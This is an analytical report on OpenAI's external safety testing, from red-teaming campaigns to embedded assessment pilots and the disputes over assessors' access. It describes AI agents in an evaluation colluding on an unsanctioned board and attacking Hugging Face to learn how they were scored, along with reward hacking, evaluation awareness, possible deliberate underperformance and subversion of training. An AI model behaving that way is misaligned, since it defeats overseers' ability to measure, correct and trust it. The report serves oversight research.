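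Feffer and colleagues listed questions to ask before, during and after a red teaming exercise. The white paper, which thanks Feffer for feedback, answers many of them, including how to choose the model version, the testers and the instructions. It says much less about how much risk is acceptable, who must fix a problem and what happens if they don't. It does say that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold developers accountable. Later assessments were meant to fill that gap. The GPT-4o system card reports mitigations and test scores in detail, but its account of the campaign omits the hours worked and the cost.

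*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) raises the broader objection that the field concentrates on technical flaws in models and products such as ChatGPT. In the military and in cybersecurity, red teams also question whether a proposed solution suits the problem. OpenAI's method covers more than the model, but a campaign still begins with a product the company intends to release.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* recounts that people involved complained of less thorough tests and too few resources, and that sources said the company wanted to keep up with its competitors. They also said that OpenAI had used only older, weaker models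 in some specialised tests, which require extra training of the model to check for dangerous abilities.

OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", according to TechBriefly (2025). OpenAI also said that no standard required the extra training, and that it followed best practices and disclosed its methods.

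A campaign's length can give a misleading idea of how much work each tester does. GPT-4's campaign lasted half a year, but each tester worked only 10 to 40 hours, which could fit into a week. The longer schedule mattered because OpenAI could change the model and have people test it again, as it did over four months with GPT-4o. Automated tests can quickly show whether an old fault has returned, but they are a much weaker substitute for repeated human testing when a product does something new. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 system card supports part of the newspaper's account, since METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to an earlier checkpoint for only seven days.

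A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the finished model, but OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions. The white paper warns that unreleased versions may be less safe than the product or have different capabilities. If OpenAI is right about these checkpoints, testers lost little by using them, but they would need access to both versions to check.

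## From testing models to checking safety claims inside the company

A red team usually tests a product that the developer plans to release soon. By then the developer has spent months training the model and may have let its own staff use it. If the model misbehaved during that time, the final version may show no sign of it.

In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The nonprofit evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have mainly sought information about how the evaluation was scored.

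Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who tested only the final checkpoint could not have caught this behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo studies scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It had an interest in this conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself. But the argument holds for the Hugging Face attack, which happened before there was a final checkpoint to test.

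Apollo also pointed to risks that remain even when a final checkpoint is available. A model can do damage while only the company's employees use it, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and what staff do after an alarm. An outsider who has only the model can't check either of these.

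Models can also sometimes tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A deceptive model could then behave well until its release. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an example in which Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release or make OpenAI remove the skill being tested. This would give a scheming model a reason to do badly on purpose. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning traces (records of its intermediate reasoning) contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear. Apollo could find this out only because OpenAI had given it the traces.

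### Outside assessment before the pilots

OpenAI had already used outsiders for more than red teaming. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of assessment. One is independent evaluation, in which outside laboratories apply their own methods to early checkpoints. For GPT-5, they examined scheming, offensive hacking, long autonomous tasks and planning laboratory work. Some tested versions with fewer mitigations or read the model's reasoning directly.

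In a methodology review, outsiders check the company's own experiments. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained them further to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outside organisations have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so the reviewers studied OpenAI's methods and results and recommended changes. The company adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting others.

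In the remaining form, expert probing, biology specialists tried their own scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request. They scored how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming because the experts judge what the model can do, while red teamers attack its safeguards.

OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and said payment never depended on the results. Assessors needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, and the contract excerpts treated the output of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts did not limit its reasons for refusing approval to those two.

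The May 2026 playbook addresses a different weakness, that a test score can mean little without details of how the evaluators got it. OpenAI distinguishes an evaluation, which is a particular test, from an assessment, a broader judgement that may also draw on documents and interviews. It recommends that an evaluation report state the claim under test, the kinds of tasks, and the exact system, including the model's tools and safeguards. The report should also explain how the evaluators drew out the model's best performance, and how many tokens and attempts and how much time and money this took.

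These details can greatly change a result. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the token budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. Reporting only the result for the smaller budget would have understated the danger.

Evaluators should also disclose how they checked for distorted results. A model may refuse the task, have seen the answers in training, or exploit a flaw in the scoring (reward hacking). METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers disqualified successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

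OpenAI left open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. That became the main subject of its first embedded assessments six months later.

### Ahmad's priorities and principles

OpenAI's 2025 account and its playbook list only the company as author. Ahmad herself wrote the document on priorities and principles for third-party assessments, which OpenAI published on 22 September 2026. The same day, the company said it would open its models to independent scrutiny earlier in development.

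According to Constantin's summary, the document defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model's safety that can be tested against evidence. The claim should state the risks and conditions it covers, as well as its assumptions and limits. "This model is safe" would not meet that standard. "This training run did not reward the model for getting around its restrictions" comes much closer, but it would still have to specify which restrictions and how the company checked.

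A safety case combines such claims into a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. It must also state its assumptions, its uncertainties and the remaining risk. A critic can then object to a particular step and ask for the evidence behind it.

Ahmad's four areas for assessment include safety cases, covering training, evaluation, and use inside and outside the company. OpenAI expects several assessors to divide this work according to their expertise. They would check whether the evidence is sound and whether the team kept to the conditions in its safety case. They would also examine whether training methods reward deception, reward hacking or getting around restrictions. Checking what the team did goes beyond ordinary red teaming, because a model's answers can't show whether the team kept to those conditions.

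Ahmad also wants assessors to test whether the safeguards around the models withstand jailbreaks and stop the models from giving people dangerous new abilities in hacking or biology. For this, they would have grey-box access, meaning partial knowledge of how the system works inside. This falls between black-box access, which shows only what goes in and what comes out, and white-box access, which opens the internals fully. OpenAI also wants authorised tests under realistic conditions, including tests of how agents interact with access controls and sandboxes, which are closed environments for running software.

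According to the document, access should let assessors "challenge our assumptions", find risks the company missed and reach their own conclusions. Ahmad's seven principles include time for the developer to fix problems before the assessor publishes them, and developers may also request redactions. A delay makes sense for a jailbreak, since early publication would help attackers, and the safe harbour proposal also allowed for one. A delay is harder to justify when an assessor finds that staff ignored a condition in a safety case, because attackers gain little from learning that.

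The assessors also need a safety case to assess. Six days after Ahmad's document came out, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company thought it should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. But it acknowledged that it would be difficult to make the documents as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

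### The four embedded pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first embedded assessors. The company told NPR that they could publish their findings after it redacted confidential information. Beyond that, the four arrangements differ considerably:

| Assessor | Question | Access | Readers and publication |
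|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would the safeguards detect it? | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, and some researchers | Two public reports, subject to redactions |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems during training? | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses on its own platform | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings for the public |
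| METR | What misbehaviour did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss in its largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run | Public findings, subject to redactions |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety case documents | A public report on released models only; the full findings go to a board committee |

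Apollo is sending six people for four months. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, and OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a separate METR assessment of its monitoring. Goodfire's embedded interpretability researchers will mostly help OpenAI's own staff find and fix problems. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and been turned down. Goodfire's work may be useful, but as an independent check on OpenAI it probably deserves less weight than the other three.

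Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms. Transluce staff have six weeks at OpenAI from early December. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce has to request any additional access, and it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

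At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce cannot publish results about any such model. This is a serious restriction because the public has no other way to learn about these models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. Any response to an unpublished finding will therefore depend on the committee's members and OpenAI's executives.

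### From a claim to a published report

Apollo's pilot covers four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had proposed almost the same list about six weeks earlier, so the assessor seems to have had real influence on the questions.

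To check the claim about training, Apollo's staff can examine training data and records of changes to the training, run their own tests on checkpoints, and ask OpenAI researchers for context. If they found that a scoring program had given high marks to a model that ignored a restriction, they would want to know how often this happened and whether later checkpoints ignored restrictions more. If later checkpoints did, that would cast serious doubt on the claim.

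Apollo plans to cover training in one report, and tests, internal use and detection in another. Each will describe the methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. In the invented case, readers might learn that training had rewarded the wrong behaviour, but not what the task was or how often this happened.

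The rules are stricter for what Apollo learns by talking to employees. If a researcher mentioned the faulty scoring program in conversation, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it, which the agreement calls attestation, or if Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but may not publish what the employee said.

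Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. The terms improve on the 2025 contract excerpts, under which OpenAI had to approve every publication. Readers will at least know when evidence is missing and won't mistake the gap for good news. But they still won't have that evidence, and a report with many gaps could leave the claim unresolved.

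That possibility became more serious within three weeks of the announcement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). If Meinke is right, Apollo could still learn whether that part of the training rewarded subversion, but it could hardly judge whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, because the evidence for that lies outside training.

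### The dispute over "employee-like access"

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. The pilots give less access than that, and Transluce said in its announcement that its terms were not comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She argued that interviews matter because employees can tell assessors what they are missing.

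Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI said assessors could ask to speak to more people, but under this arrangement an employee still cannot raise a concern about the company in confidence.

Employees may have had other reasons for caution. In October, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outsiders as they had before. This is one side's account of a dispute, but if they are right, even an approved interview may reveal less than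 it would have a few months earlier. Korbak later called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, also thought the pilots fell short of the pledge. But he welcomed them because the partners were credible and OpenAI had invited them voluntarily. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord, and he found that plausible. He hoped the pilots would lead to the access Altman had described.

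Ahmad defended the access on X, saying the company was giving assessors "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use" and choosing those that mattered most for key safety claims. Her account is compatible with Von Arx's, because access can be both deep and narrow. Training records and raw reasoning are far more than the testers of GPT-4 had. They may be enough to check a well-defined claim, and six people could not have read everything at OpenAI in four months. But narrow access is a poor way to find problems that nobody has yet turned into claims. The Hugging Face attack was roughly that kind of surprise, and what Altman promised would have helped more with finding such problems.

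OpenAI also answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and help develop best practices. The practice is new, but assessors had some guidance. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had come out in September and warned that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over the company's decisions. Transluce plans to document its conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

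Researchers have also proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers, from time-limited audits of a system at level 1 to continuous verification that can withstand deception at level 4. The pilots look closest to level 1, though this is an inference from their terms, not a rating by anyone involved. Examining training records goes further than testing a finished system. But under the known terms, the pilots last only weeks or months, and assessors who have to request anything outside the agreed scope would have trouble noticing if the company withheld something. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.
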